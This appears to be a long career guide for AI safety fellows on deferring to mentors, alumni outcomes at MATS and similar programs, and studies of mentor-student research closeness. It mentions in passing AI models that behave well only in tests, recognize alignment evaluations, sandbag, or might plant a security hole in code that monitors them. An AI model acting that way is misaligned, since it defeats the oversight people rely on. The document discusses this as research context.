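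These examples show that a fellow can learn an agenda and publicly criticize it, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. MATS had 89 fellows in the summer 2022 and winter 2022–23 cohorts combined, and Lang worked on two of the three critiques Kidd chose. Only Matolcsi was clearly criticizing his own mentor's agenda. All three agendas are also theoretical, so a critic can make progress by reading closely and checking the mathematics. A fellow in an Empirical stream who doubts that the experiments will reduce risk may find it harder to publish a critique.

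### Finding the disagreement

Fellows in the January 2027 cohort should have about two months between receiving an offer and starting work. This is the best time to write down their own threat model, before the mentor has much chance to influence it. A page is enough to explain what they expect to go wrong, how likely it seems, and what kind of research might help. Dating the page and leaving it unedited preserves a record of their original views, which are easy to forget.

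Lang did something similar with shard theory. He knew that another researcher had already written a summary, but he waited to read it until he had published his own post, so that his account would be more independent. He then listed the points he had missed or underemphasized. A fellow can compare their page with the mentor's papers in the same way.

Once the program starts, the fellow should explain the mentor's view back until the mentor accepts the explanation. This might take ten minutes at the end of two or three meetings. Lang's post shows how someone can misunderstand a view without this kind of check. He couldn't tell exactly what one of the ten claims meant, and said he could have asked its proponents but was too impatient. He misunderstood another claim, about whether training produces agents that choose plans by trying to get a high score from an internal judge. After a reader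 pointed him to a clarification from Turner, Lang found he basically agreed with what Turner had meant.

The fellow can then divide the agenda into separate claims and mark the ones they doubt. Kidd recommends doing this with a report by Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk into a series of premises and estimates the probability of each. Readers can substitute their own estimates or object to how he structured the argument.

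### An example with three conditions

Suppose a mentor's team is building a detector that shows when a model has recognized that it is being tested. The project will reduce risk only if three conditions hold in sequence. Both people estimate the probability of each condition on the assumption that the previous ones hold:

| Condition | Mentor | Fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Models that behave well only in tests become a serious danger | 0.8 | 0.8 |
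| The detector works on those models | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Companies delay a release when the detector raises an alarm | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The mentor's estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, and the fellow's is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.112. The mentor thinks the project is three times as likely to help as the fellow does, and they differ only on what companies will do. Even if the mentor convinced the fellow that the first two conditions were certain, the fellow's estimate would rise only to 0.2, still below the mentor's 0.336.

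Without these numbers, the fellow might have vaguely felt that the project was pointless, and either kept quiet or argued about the detector. Now the fellow and mentor can look for cases where a company delayed a release because of a worrying test result. If they found several, the fellow might raise their third estimate to 0.4, which would double their total to 0.22. If they found that companies had ignored such results, the mentor should lower their own third estimate. Bailey's doubts about evaluations were also about whether anyone with power would respond to them.

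The numbers are only guesses, and the list of conditions may be wrong. The mentor might say that the detector would be useful even if no company delayed a release, because researchers could use it to design better tests. In that case the fellow has left out a way the project could help, and multiplying the three numbers underestimates its value. So the fellow should ask the mentor whether the list is right before either of them estimates anything.

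Next the fellow should discuss the disputed condition with people in other streams. Here the best person to ask would be a mentor or experienced fellow in AI policy who knows how companies make release decisions. If five other newcomers also say 0.2, they may all have heard the same argument, so their agreement may not be independent evidence. Kidd's memo also recommends a "builder/breaker" exercise, in which one person proposes a plan and another looks for flaws. The fellow will learn more by playing the builder and defending the mentor's 0.6 than by attacking it.

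The fellow can then revise the project to address the weak condition. For example, they could find out what evidence a company already considers before a release and design the detector's output to match it. The change belongs in the Research Plan, next to the ways the project might fail. The mentor will probably read the plan in week five, and most mentors would rather hear about a disagreement before then, so it is better to raise it in a meeting around week three.

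### Changing project or mentor

A large disagreement isn't enough reason to leave a project, because the fellow also needs something better to do. Suppose the stream offers another project that would be equally valuable if it worked. The fellow gives it a 15% chance, and the mentor gives it 20%. The fellow should prefer it to the detector, which they give an 11% chance, while the mentor, who gives the detector 34%, should still prefer the detector. If the fellow gave the other project only a 5% chance, they would do better to stay with the detector despite the disagreement. They also have to consider what they would learn from each project, which may matter more than its direct effect when it is their first.

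Changing projects is usually easier than changing mentors. A fellow can stay in the same stream, keep the mentor's support for an extension, and move to work whose assumptions they find more convincing. If they disagree with assumptions behind all of the stream's work, changing projects won't help much.

Fellows can change mentors, or at least could in 2023. MATS said that year that several fellows had switched during the program because their research interests had diverged from their mentors', and a few more did so that summer. There are no figures on how those fellows did afterward. In a 12-week program, someone who switches at the end of week five has seven weeks left and may need one or two of them to choose a new project. The new mentor also has less time to learn about their work before deciding whether to endorse an extension.

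Fellows who are seriously considering a switch should bring it up by about week three. They can first ask the research manager or community manager which mentors have time for another fellow. They should also ask about the rules on switching before they accept an offer, since a program that allows it in principle may not have another mentor available.

### The safeguards at MATS

MATS's 2023 description of how it discouraged deference is the most complete one available. Some of those measures clearly survive, but for others there is no good recent evidence:

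| Safeguard | In 2023 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Research Plan | MATS required one a month into the in-person program, with a threat model and theory of change | Still in use in later cohorts |
| Support from someone other than the mentor | Support staff worked separately from those who evaluated fellows | Research managers support fellows and also help mentors follow projects |
| Contact between streams | MATS tried to split up streams for housing and course discussion groups | Streams still mix, but it is unclear whether MATS deliberately separates their members |
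| Seminars with opposing views | Part of the program | Unclear |
| Switching mentors | Several fellows did | Unclear; fellows in the Anthropic stream try projects before getting a primary mentor |

The change in support staff matters most for a fellow with doubts about the agenda. MATS originally separated support from evaluation so that fellows could get help with problems they wouldn't take to a mentor. Research managers know the projects better, so they are more useful for discussing theory of change. But the role began with weekly reports to the mentor, so fellows who think the agenda is mistaken should ask their research manager what gets passed on before saying so.

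The Research Plan protects against deference only when fellows use it to test the mentor's theory of change instead of repeating it. Without a direct measure of deference, no one can tell which of these safeguards reduces it most, or whether any of them reduces it much.

### Signs of too much or too little deference

A fellow is probably deferring too much if they can't name an objection to the agenda that the mentor would consider serious. Other warning signs are being unable to explain the mentor's terms to a friend from another stream, and changing their mind as soon as the mentor does, before hearing why. If their threat model in week five is completely different from the one on the page they wrote before arriving, they should be able to say which arguments or results changed it, and not just that everyone around them agrees, even if everyone is right.

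A fellow can agree with their mentor without deferring to them. Someone who chose the stream because they found its theory of change convincing may still find it convincing at the end, and doesn't need to invent a disagreement to look independent.

Fellows who defer too little tend to hear "that isn't what I think" from their mentors repeatedly. They raise objections that the mentor answered in a paper two years ago, or reject routine advice about experiments because they want to work everything out from first principles. They may also rewrite their theory of change every week and reach the middle of the program without a result. Such a fellow should choose a small project from the mentor's list, do it the mentor's way for two weeks, and save objections until there are results to discuss.

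## Whether fellows stay in their first stream's line of work

After the program, a fellow can stay in the first stream's line of work (its research agenda or a closely related method), move to another part of AI safety, or leave the field. Most published figures only separate people who left the field from everyone else. If 80 of 100 former fellows work in AI safety, all 80 might still be pursuing their mentor's agenda, or none might be. Someone who went from mathematical theory to political advocacy counts as retained, as does someone who took a job on their mentor's team.

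### What the published figures measure

MATS has published several figures about its alumni. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives one for the first Astra cohort, and *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* gives one for Anthropic's program.

| Source and date | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni of its first four programs (46% of them) | 49% worked or interned in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, 1.4% worked on AI capabilities |
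| MATS, December 2024 | 18 of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, about five months after it ended | 61% worked full-time on AI safety, 22% did some safety work, 17% had no job |
| MATS, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni who volunteered to answer | Shares that contradict each other |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 (method unpublished) | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
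| Constellation, for its January 2026 cohort | The first Astra cohort (number unpublished) | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety |
| *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, 2026 | Past cohorts of a program with more than 200 fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

The 2024 survey is the easiest to interpret because MATS gave the response rate. Its first four programs had about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 who answered (78%) were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

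The categories are also imprecise. Someone doing independent research might have a long grant or be between jobs, and one respondent called that life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". MATS identified three alumni who said they worked on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), though two had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Only one of the three had clearly left AI safety. According to MATS, that person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was working on safety-related startups at an incubator.

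The 61% in the extension follow-up was 11 of 18 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 80%. They had also passed a second round of selection to enter the extension, so fellows in general may have done worse. The three people outside AI safety were apparently the three without a job. MATS thought such cases often resulted from a lack of backup plans, trouble moving from supervised research into industry, or gaps in skills and experience. These three may have wanted to continue their mentor's work but found nobody to pay for it, rather than deciding it was a mistake.

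We can't tell from the 2025 survey where alumni work. MATS's table covers the 106 respondents it could assign to a cohort. Its rows add up to about 95% who worked at an AI safety organization and 81% who worked at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). If these figures are right, at least 76% must be in both groups. It is hard to believe that four-fifths of these alumni worked at frontier labs, although the two categories could overlap if people counted a lab's safety team as a safety organization. The text beneath the table gives a different range, "50–80%+", for those working at safety nonprofits or companies. Respondents may have listed past employers as well, or someone may have made a mistake in processing the answers. MATS also warns, in its overview of the analyses, that the survey attracts engaged and successful alumni and is best used as an upper bound.

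MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at its latest figure of 75%. In January 2026 it put the share at about 80%, and its homepage still listed 80% in August. The new figure covers only alumni from before 2026, so the share could have dropped because people have left, because MATS is counting a different group, or because it has become stricter about what counts.

Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring whether fellows stay near their first mentor, because it counts people who joined the mentor's employer. But Anthropic's research ranges from interpretability to model welfare, so a fellow could join the company and work on a different agenda.

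### The missing dataset

None of these programs has published data connecting a fellow's first mentor with the topic of their later work. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists one analysis of what predicts alumni publications and another of where alumni go, but neither makes this connection.

MATS could probably measure how many fellows stay in their first stream's line of work using records it already has. It knows who mentored each fellow and has matched many alumni to their publications. Researchers could label each alumnus's recent papers by topic, without knowing who the first mentor was, and then compare the labels with the first stream's agenda. Alumni who don't publish would need a short questionnaire.

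The result would need a baseline, because some people would end up in their first topic by chance. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that research at MATS was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% theories of agency, 10% governance and 9% security. If alumni chose later topics at random in those proportions, about 20% would still match their first one. So if a study found that half of alumni worked on their original topic, that would be well above chance, but chance could still account for part of it.

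### What keeps fellows in the same line

The extension gives most fellows their first reason to stay in their stream's line of work. MATS estimates that it accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get in, and mentors can most easily endorse a plan they understand, usually the next stage of the current project.

Fellows also have unfinished work. Almost all those in the spring 2024 extension told MATS they continued because they were excited about their research. They felt they had only started to build momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published a paper, a blog post or code.

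These papers matter for getting hired. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to their career. Kidd says that fellows who finish MATS without a strong result often find that having attended isn't enough. A fellow who changes topic in week 12 may therefore have to give up the only evidence of what they can do. Some fellows continue their MATS work long after the extension ends. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a PhD in London and was trying to build it around an idea from MATS.

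A reference from the mentor also helps, and sometimes the mentor's own organization has a job. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterward. Constellation says it expects many fellows to join organizations that take part in the program. Another respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to work on Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

This pull is stronger when the mentor's organization is hiring. Many fellows in the spring 2024 extension hoped to join a frontier lab, but when MATS followed up, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical role outside safety. By early 2026 the market looked better for people who met the hiring standard. Kidd reported that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. A fellow whose mentor runs a two-person nonprofit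 is less likely to be offered a job there.

The extension can also loosen a fellow's ties to the mentor. Mentors usually meet fellows less often than in the main program, and fellows are expected to manage on their own. Sara Price, who took part in spring 2024, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. A fellow could spend a year in the extension and finish with a research agenda very different from the mentor's.

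It is hard to tell how much the extension itself keeps people in a line of work, since fellows who love an agenda are more likely to apply for an extension. The best evidence would come from comparing fellows whom MATS narrowly accepted for the extension with those it narrowly rejected. MATS rejects so few applicants in each cohort that it would have to combine data from several years.

### What moves fellows elsewhere

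Daniel Tan's case shows how poor fit and changed beliefs can combine. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes how he became convinced that researchers would soon understand language models from end to end. His optimism came from a method that used sparse autoencoders to trace how parts of a network work together. At a hackathon, he built a tool for displaying the method's results. He then joined the training phase of Nanda's stream for summer 2024, where he and a partner tried to extend the method.

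The results were mediocre. Tan concluded that existing sparse autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about these mechanisms. He later looked for the parts of a small Google model that make it refuse requests, and found little of interest. By the end of the year he thought that models were too messy inside to fit the field's favorite theories, and that researchers spent too much effort proving that a particular method worked.

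He also admitted that his experiments weren't very good and hadn't told him much about the details. He blamed his slow progress partly on a lack of mentorship, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but mostly on a lack of motivation. He wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs were, and didn't enjoy improving mathematical tools that seemed far removed from that question. In January 2025 he was due to start in Owain Evans's stream, where he expected to learn about models mainly from experiments on their behavior.

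Tan didn't enjoy working on tools, which was a better reason to leave interpretability than his results. A better autoencoder might have come along the next year, and he knew that other people were becoming more optimistic about the field just as he was giving up on it, but a better tool wouldn't have made him enjoy the work. The timing was also convenient, because he had been through Nanda's training but hadn't gone on to three months in the stream, so he had no extension or half-finished fellowship paper to give up.

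People who like their work and are good at it can still switch when their theory of change shifts. Bailey went back to evaluations after governments began to pay attention to them. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alum was considering a move from technical research to governance because so few people in governance seemed to have technical knowledge. In the extension survey, most of the 16 fellows who answered were uncertain about their direction, and their doubts included which research agendas were most promising. A few wondered whether to work on a different cause, or whether alignment was solvable.

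The job market also leads people to change their line of work, regardless of their research views. MATS found that few fellows in the spring 2024 extension had got their first- or second-choice career. According to Kidd, organizations mostly want to hire people who can advance existing agendas through experiments, and almost nobody advertises for people to invent new ones. A fellow from a theoretical stream may therefore have to take an experimental job or rely on grants. Another respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for years to any AI safety job that suited their circumstances, and found short-term grants too stressful.

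Other fellows can open up new options too. Marius Hobbhahn joined Hubinger's stream in the winter of 2022–23 and went on to run Apollo Research. He told MATS that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the program, because it let the founders get to know each other and watch each other's research before committing to anything. That is a reason to spend time with people from other streams even when the current project is going well.

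### When the mentor changes agenda

Sometimes the mentor changes research direction while the fellow continues in the original one. In his 2025 talk on "pragmatic interpretability", Nanda said that the field had historically fixed on a few narrow theories of change. One was to reverse-engineer a model so completely that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. His team had replaced that goal with proxy tasks on today's models.

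Nanda's main example was the Anthropic model that recognized its alignment tests. Researchers had compared the model's internal activity when it read that it was in a test with its activity when it read that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked without anything like a full understanding of the network. He still thought sparse autoencoders were good for suggesting explanations when researchers had no idea what was happening inside a model, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

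Three hypothetical fellows joined Nanda in early 2024 to work on sparse autoencoders. Two years later, the first is still trying to make autoencoders more accurate. The second has followed Nanda into studying how models recognize tests. The third designs tests for deception at another organization and does not study models' internals.

The first fellow has stayed with the method and the second with the mentor. The third has left both, but may still be working on the danger that led them to join the stream, which is that a model could hide its real behavior. A survey about "interpretability" would count the first two as having stayed, while MATS's 75% figure would include all three.

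Researchers measuring whether fellows stay should therefore record the mentor's agenda when each fellow joined and, separately, whether the fellow followed the mentor's later changes. Measured against the original agenda, the second fellow has partly left. It would be strange to hold that against them if they had heard Nanda's reasons and agreed. If they switched because Nanda did, they stayed with their mentor by deferring to him.

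Former fellows who make a move like Nanda's can still use skills from their first stream. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers can still contribute their experience of working with a model's internals and finding out why it did something. For example, if a model put a serious security hole in the code that monitors it, someone would have to work out whether it did so deliberately or out of confusion. A fellow who learned to test explanations carefully while studying autoencoders could use that skill in the investigation.

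Tan left the stream's line of work partly for reasons that its mentor, Nanda, came to share. In December 2024, Tan complained that interpretability researchers were too attached to their methods and should concentrate on the question. Nanda said something similar in a public talk the following year, though the two still disagreed about how useful a model's internals were.

### Six careers

These examples come mostly from pages where MATS and Constellation advertise their programs. Both feature alumni who did well, so the examples show that each path is possible but not how common it is.

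| Person | First stream in the program | Latest listed work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naci Cankaya | Mauricio Baker, AI policy (MATS) | Ways to verify AI agreements, at the nonprofit MIRI | Same line |
| Aryan Bhatt | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research (Astra) | Leads a team at Redwood Research | Probably the same line |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda, interpretability (MATS) | Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute | Same line, with new uses |
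| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI (MATS) | Alignment stress-testing at Anthropic | Other AI safety work |
| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, theory of agents (MATS) | Researcher at the AI Futures Project | Other AI safety work |
| Anonymous alumnus | Unpublished (MATS) | Pretraining at Anthropic, as of 2024 | Outside AI safety |

Cankaya is the clearest case of staying, though he didn't join his mentor's organization. Verification was one of the topics in Baker's stream, and Cankaya now works on ways to check that countries and companies are keeping to limits on AI. Baker's stream may not be the only reason, because Cankaya had already researched AI hardware under another mentor at SPAR.

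Bloom worked in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24 and created a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders. His team at the institute now combines interpretability with research on monitoring models and the risk of losing control of them. It recently published work on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This work resembles Nanda's newer agenda, but the institute has its own reasons to care about models that cheat on tests, so it is unclear how much Nanda influenced the change.

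Treutlein is harder to classify because he and his first mentor, Hubinger, ended up close again, but both had moved on from the theoretical work they did together. In summer 2022 they worked on how people could safely use AI systems that only make predictions. Treutlein followed this with a paper on how to reward such systems for honest predictions, then started a PhD at Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on stress-testing safety methods to find ways they could fail. Hubinger had also moved to Anthropic.

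Larsen moved furthest among those who stayed in AI safety. Before MATS he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked the mathematics, and had no view about which parts of alignment mattered. He worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter, and continued at MIRI. He then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and later joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Larsen says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the problem and helped him focus on its most important parts. If so, the program helped him form the judgment he later used to choose different work, which is what MATS says it wants.

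The final row is vague because safety programs don't publish success stories about fellows who join pretraining teams. The 2024 survey also includes a postdoctoral researcher who works on other subjects and thinks about alignment in their spare time. Neither person's first stream is public, so we can't tell whether they disliked their mentor's agenda, couldn't find a job in it or got a better offer.

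Hubinger's former fellows have taken different paths. Besides Treutlein and Hobbhahn, MATS features Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, and Nina Panickssery, who wrote a prizewinning paper on steering a language model through its internal activity and then joined Anthropic. Two of the four went to Anthropic, where Hubinger works, and the other two now lead organizations with their own agendas. MATS presumably doesn't feature all of Hubinger's former fellows, but these four are enough to show that a first stream needn't settle what someone does next.

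### How to decide at the end of the program

In a 12-week program, week six or seven is a good time to start deciding. By then the fellow has written the Research Plan and has some results, and there is still time to talk to other mentors. The last week is too late, because fellows need an endorsement before the extension begins.

Fellows should first ask the mentor whether they still expect to be working on this agenda in a year, and what might change that. A fellow who asked Nanda in the year before he announced his new approach might have learned of his doubts long before the public did. Fellows may also want to ask how often the mentor will have time to meet during the extension. Alumni of MATS's spring 2024 extension advised later fellows to expect much less contact and to have a plan in case their mentor is absent.

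A fellow who has doubts should ask whether the mentor would support a different project, and whether they would write a reference for a job in another area. These questions are awkward for someone who still needs an endorsement. Bringing a specific alternative, such as a one-page plan that uses the same skills on a different problem, can make them easier. The fellow should also ask MATS whether the extension allows a change of topic or mentor. If there might be a job on the mentor's team, the fellow needs to know roughly when the team will decide, since people can wait for months on a vague hope of one.

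Fellows can also ask themselves whether they would choose this project today if they had not already spent three months on it. They can reread the threat model they wrote before the program and the conditions they thought the project depended on. If the evidence has made the weakest condition less likely, and no change to the project would fix that, they have a good reason to leave. Another good reason is that the daily work still feels like drudgery after they have learned the basic tools. Tan had this problem for six months, probably longer than most people need to notice it.

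A failed experiment isn't enough reason by itself to leave a line of work, because most research includes plenty of them. It also isn't enough that a different agenda has become fashionable or that the mentor has moved to one. A fellow whose mentor moves should ask why and decide whether the reasons apply to their own project. Sometimes the reasons won't apply, and an agenda that has just lost its best-known supporter may have more room for someone who still believes in it.

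Leaving also depends on having somewhere to go. A fellow with a good offer in another part of AI safety can leave as soon as they think the work there is better. Without such an offer, they will usually do better to accept the extension, which pays them for at least six months while they look, and use the time to finish one project and try something else. They should tell their mentor that this is the plan.

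The second time to decide is halfway through the extension. Three of the 18 people in MATS's follow-up were still out of work five months after their extension ended. Former fellows recommend having concrete options ready before the funding stops. Job and grant applications can take months, so a fellow with a six-month extension should start applying by month three.

A fellow whose paper needs another six weeks should nearly always finish it, even if they have stopped believing in the agenda, because the next employer will want to see it. If the paper needs another six months, they can write up what they have as a short post, including what didn't work, and offer the remaining work to the next fellow in the stream.

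## What studies of scientists show about staying close to a mentor

Researchers who study academic careers have the kind of data that alignment fellowships lack. Scientists record who trained whom on a website called the Academic Family Tree, and researchers can link those records to the papers that mentors and students later published. They have mainly used the data to study whether students do better when they stay close to their mentor's work. Closeness can mean sharing the mentor's topics, writing papers with the mentor, or working with the mentor's other collaborators, and the answer depends a good deal on which of these the researchers measure.

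### Two answers about shared topics

Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, found that scientists who stayed closer to their advisor's research tended to have better early careers, although young scientists often hear that they should set themselves apart. The study followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained under 5,632 advisors at US universities between 1985 and 2009 and then got faculty jobs. In their first ten years running their own labs, scientists whose research overlapped more with their advisor's published more papers, received more citations, and were more likely to win an R01, the standard US government grant for an independent biomedical project.

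Overlap could help because the advisor passes on know-how that is hard to write down, or because the student benefits from the advisor's reputation. It could also hurt if reviewers doubt the student's independence or if the two compete for the same discoveries. Ding and colleagues think know-how explains most of the benefit. In what seems to be an earlier version of the study, with 15,271 scientists, they found that overlap helped less as the advisor's status rose, for example after a major award. If students had mainly been benefiting from their advisor's reputation, overlap should have helped more as the advisor's status rose.

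Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, concluded that students can stay too close to their mentors. They analyzed about 500,000 student-mentor pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics from 1960 to 2021. They linked two papers if a later paper cited both, and measured distance as the average number of links between a student's papers and the mentor's. Students' citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. The curve had the same shape when the researchers measured distance by comparing the content of titles and abstracts instead.

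Distance from the mentor still explains only a small part of the variation in impact. The full statistical model, which also included the student's output and career length and the mentor's citations, explained about 20% of the variation in chemistry and neuroscience and 16% in physics, so distance alone must explain less.

Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary and secondary ones, with the primary topics accounting for a larger share of the mentor's papers. Highly cited students who eventually overtook their mentors tended to start in the secondary topics. This is weaker support for picking up a mentor's side project than it may seem, because part of the result follows from the definitions. A mentor has published less on a secondary topic, so a student can more easily outdo them there. In chemistry, about 37% of students had more impact than their mentor only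 in the secondary topics, while 1% did so only in the primary ones.

### Why the answers differ

Field is probably not the reason. Ding and colleagues studied biomedicine, and Xing and colleagues found the same curve in physics, chemistry and neuroscience, which overlaps with biomedicine.

How closeness is measured could matter more. Suppose a scientist's impact is 10 − (d − 3)², where d is the distance from the mentor's topics. At distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, impact would be 6, 9, 10, 9 and 6. Researchers who sampled only people at distances of 3 to 5 would find that closer was better, and those who sampled only people at 1 to 3 would find the opposite. New biomedical faculty may mostly be farther from their mentors' topics than the peak. This is only a possibility, because the two studies have no common scale of distance.

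The evidence on timing is better. In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 239,931 mentor-student pairs in the biosciences. They measured the share of each student's training topics that reappeared in later papers. The outcome was the number of papers each person published per year in 6,847 highly cited journals. They then compared people with similar mentors and similar training records, excluding anyone who never published in such a journal after training.

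Their results changed sign with the period they used:

| When the researchers measured topics | When they counted papers | Extra papers per year for people who kept more of their topics |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 after training | Same years | +0.35 |
| Years 1–10 | Same years | −0.29 |
| Years 1–20 | Same years | −1.03 |
| Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 | +0.51 |
| Years 1–3 | Years 6–20 | +0.55 |

In the last two rows, people who stayed close to their mentors early on were still ahead many years later. This casts doubt on the pattern the first three rows seem to show, that staying close helps at first and does harm later. People who kept their old topics for a whole career published fewer papers, which may mean that productive people branch out as they go, or that branching out makes people productive.

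The advantage in the last two rows may also be too large. Someone who writes eight papers in three years has more chances to return to an old topic than someone who writes one, and will probably keep writing more. Zeng and colleagues describe adjusting for output during training, but not during those three years. In a different model, keeping another tenth of one's topics was associated with only 3.7% more papers in years 4 to 10 and 2.5% more in years 6 to 20. When they separately analyzed whether people published in these journals at all and how much those people published, they found no clear link between early topics and either outcome for years 6 to 20.

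The findings of the two main studies could both hold if students do best by starting near their mentor's topics and moving away later. Ding and colleagues looked at the first decade of independence, while Xing and colleagues limited their main comparisons to careers of at least 30 years. Xing and colleagues found roughly this pattern. For the average student, impact from new topics overtook impact from the mentor's primary topics only after about 20 years, though the shift came sooner for students who outdid their mentors.

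The choice of outcome probably matters too. Grant reviewers want to know that an applicant can do the work, and experience on an advisor's topic is good evidence of that. It is weaker evidence that other scientists will find the results important. Ding and colleagues' result is more convincing on funding than on influence. In their earlier version, they found only weak evidence that overlap increased scientific impact, and they found no link in either version with disruptiveness, which is roughly how far new work displaces the work it builds on.

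### Writing papers with the mentor

Writing papers with a mentor seems to be worse for students than working on the same topics. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) followed 3,401 computer scientists who kept publishing for at least five years after their PhD. They grouped the scientists by the share of each year's papers they wrote with their former advisor. About 57% stopped publishing with their advisor almost immediately, 34% tapered off over roughly five years, and 9% continued.

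After five years, those who stopped had an average h-index of 24, compared with 22 for those who tapered off and 20 for those who carried on. (A scientist with an h-index of 24 has 24 papers with at least 24 citations each.) After ten years the averages were 38, 36 and 32, but by then only 30 people remained in the group that carried on.

Some of this gap arises because writing more papers without an advisor lowers the advisor's share of the total. Suppose two graduates each publish two leftover papers with their advisor, but one writes two other papers and the other writes 18. The advisor is on 50% of the first graduate's papers and 10% of the second's, so the second looks both more independent and more successful, although both worked with the advisor equally often. The people who stopped working with their advisor had also written less of their PhD work with them: 49% of their papers,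 compared with 69% for those who carried on. Rosenfeld and Maksimov didn't adjust for any of this when they compared the groups. They also mention Zhu Han, who published almost 50 papers with his advisor after graduating and is among the most cited 1% of researchers.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. According to Rosenfeld and Maksimov, they found that scientists who had written a larger share of their papers with their advisor were less likely to win a prize. Publishing more papers without the advisor lowers that share and may also make a prize more likely, which could explain some of the result.

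Zeng and colleagues adjusted for more variables and found a smaller effect. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were more likely to publish in highly cited journals during training. Afterward, among people who still published in those journals, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of training papers written with the mentor was associated with 4.0% fewer such papers per year over five years, and 2.3% fewer over twenty. Xing and colleagues found that lower impact was associated with continued joint work after the first five years in chemistry and neuroscience, and with heavy joint work during the first five years in physics.

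The results for shared collaborators are more favorable. In all three fields that Xing and colleagues studied, students who had more collaborators in common with their mentor had more impact. In Zeng and colleagues' data, each additional tenth of their training coauthors that students kept was associated with 5.4% more papers in highly cited journals in years 4 to 10. These figures may also be inflated, because productive people have more chances to work with old colleagues again. Still, a student can keep working with people they met through a mentor while writing fewer papers with the mentor.

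In all these comparisons, part of the apparent effect of staying close to a mentor could come from the mentor's career stage. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, examined 250,838 advisor-advisee pairs at US universities. Students of early-career advisors published more, had more coauthors per paper and were more likely to get a faculty job. In most fields, students of late-career advisors were more likely to go on to work with the advisor's collaborators without the advisor.

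### The selection problem

Students choose mentors whose interests they already share, and mentors choose students who seem likely to do well. If students who stay close to their mentor's research succeed, the closeness may have helped them, or they may have arrived well prepared for the topic. Researchers can adjust for publication records, but nobody has a record of how much a student cared about the topic beforehand.

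The people who remain in the data also differ from those who left:

| Study | Who counts | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | People who got a faculty job | Some tests compare students of the same advisor |
| Xing and colleagues | In the main comparisons, people with careers of at least 30 years | Student's output and career length, mentor's citations and number of topics |
| Zeng and colleagues | People who wrote at least one paper with their mentor in training | Student's output and number of coauthors in training, mentor's h-index, graduation year |
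| Rosenfeld and Maksimov | People who published for at least five years after the PhD | None in the main comparison |

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count people who tried early independence and then left academia. This could make early independence look better than it is. Suppose 100 students break away from their mentor early and 100 stay close, and ten in each group become famous. After 30 years, only 20 of those who broke away are still scientists, compared with 50 of those who stayed close. A researcher who studies only the remaining scientists will find that half of the independent ones became famous, compared with a fifth of the others. But students in both groups had the same 10% chance of fame at the start, and those who broke away were much more likely to leave science.

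Adjustments can also remove too much. If closeness helps students by letting them publish more, then comparing only students with equal output hides that benefit.

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, found a way to partly separate an advisor's influence from a student's choice of advisor. They argue that people choose each other for a few traits that matter to the job and are then influenced by traits they never considered. A young biomedical scientist might pick an advisor for their research topic and only later find out what they think of commercial science. Liu and colleagues therefore studied patenting. If students of advisors who patent later patent more, and few chose their advisor for that reason, the advisor probably influenced them.

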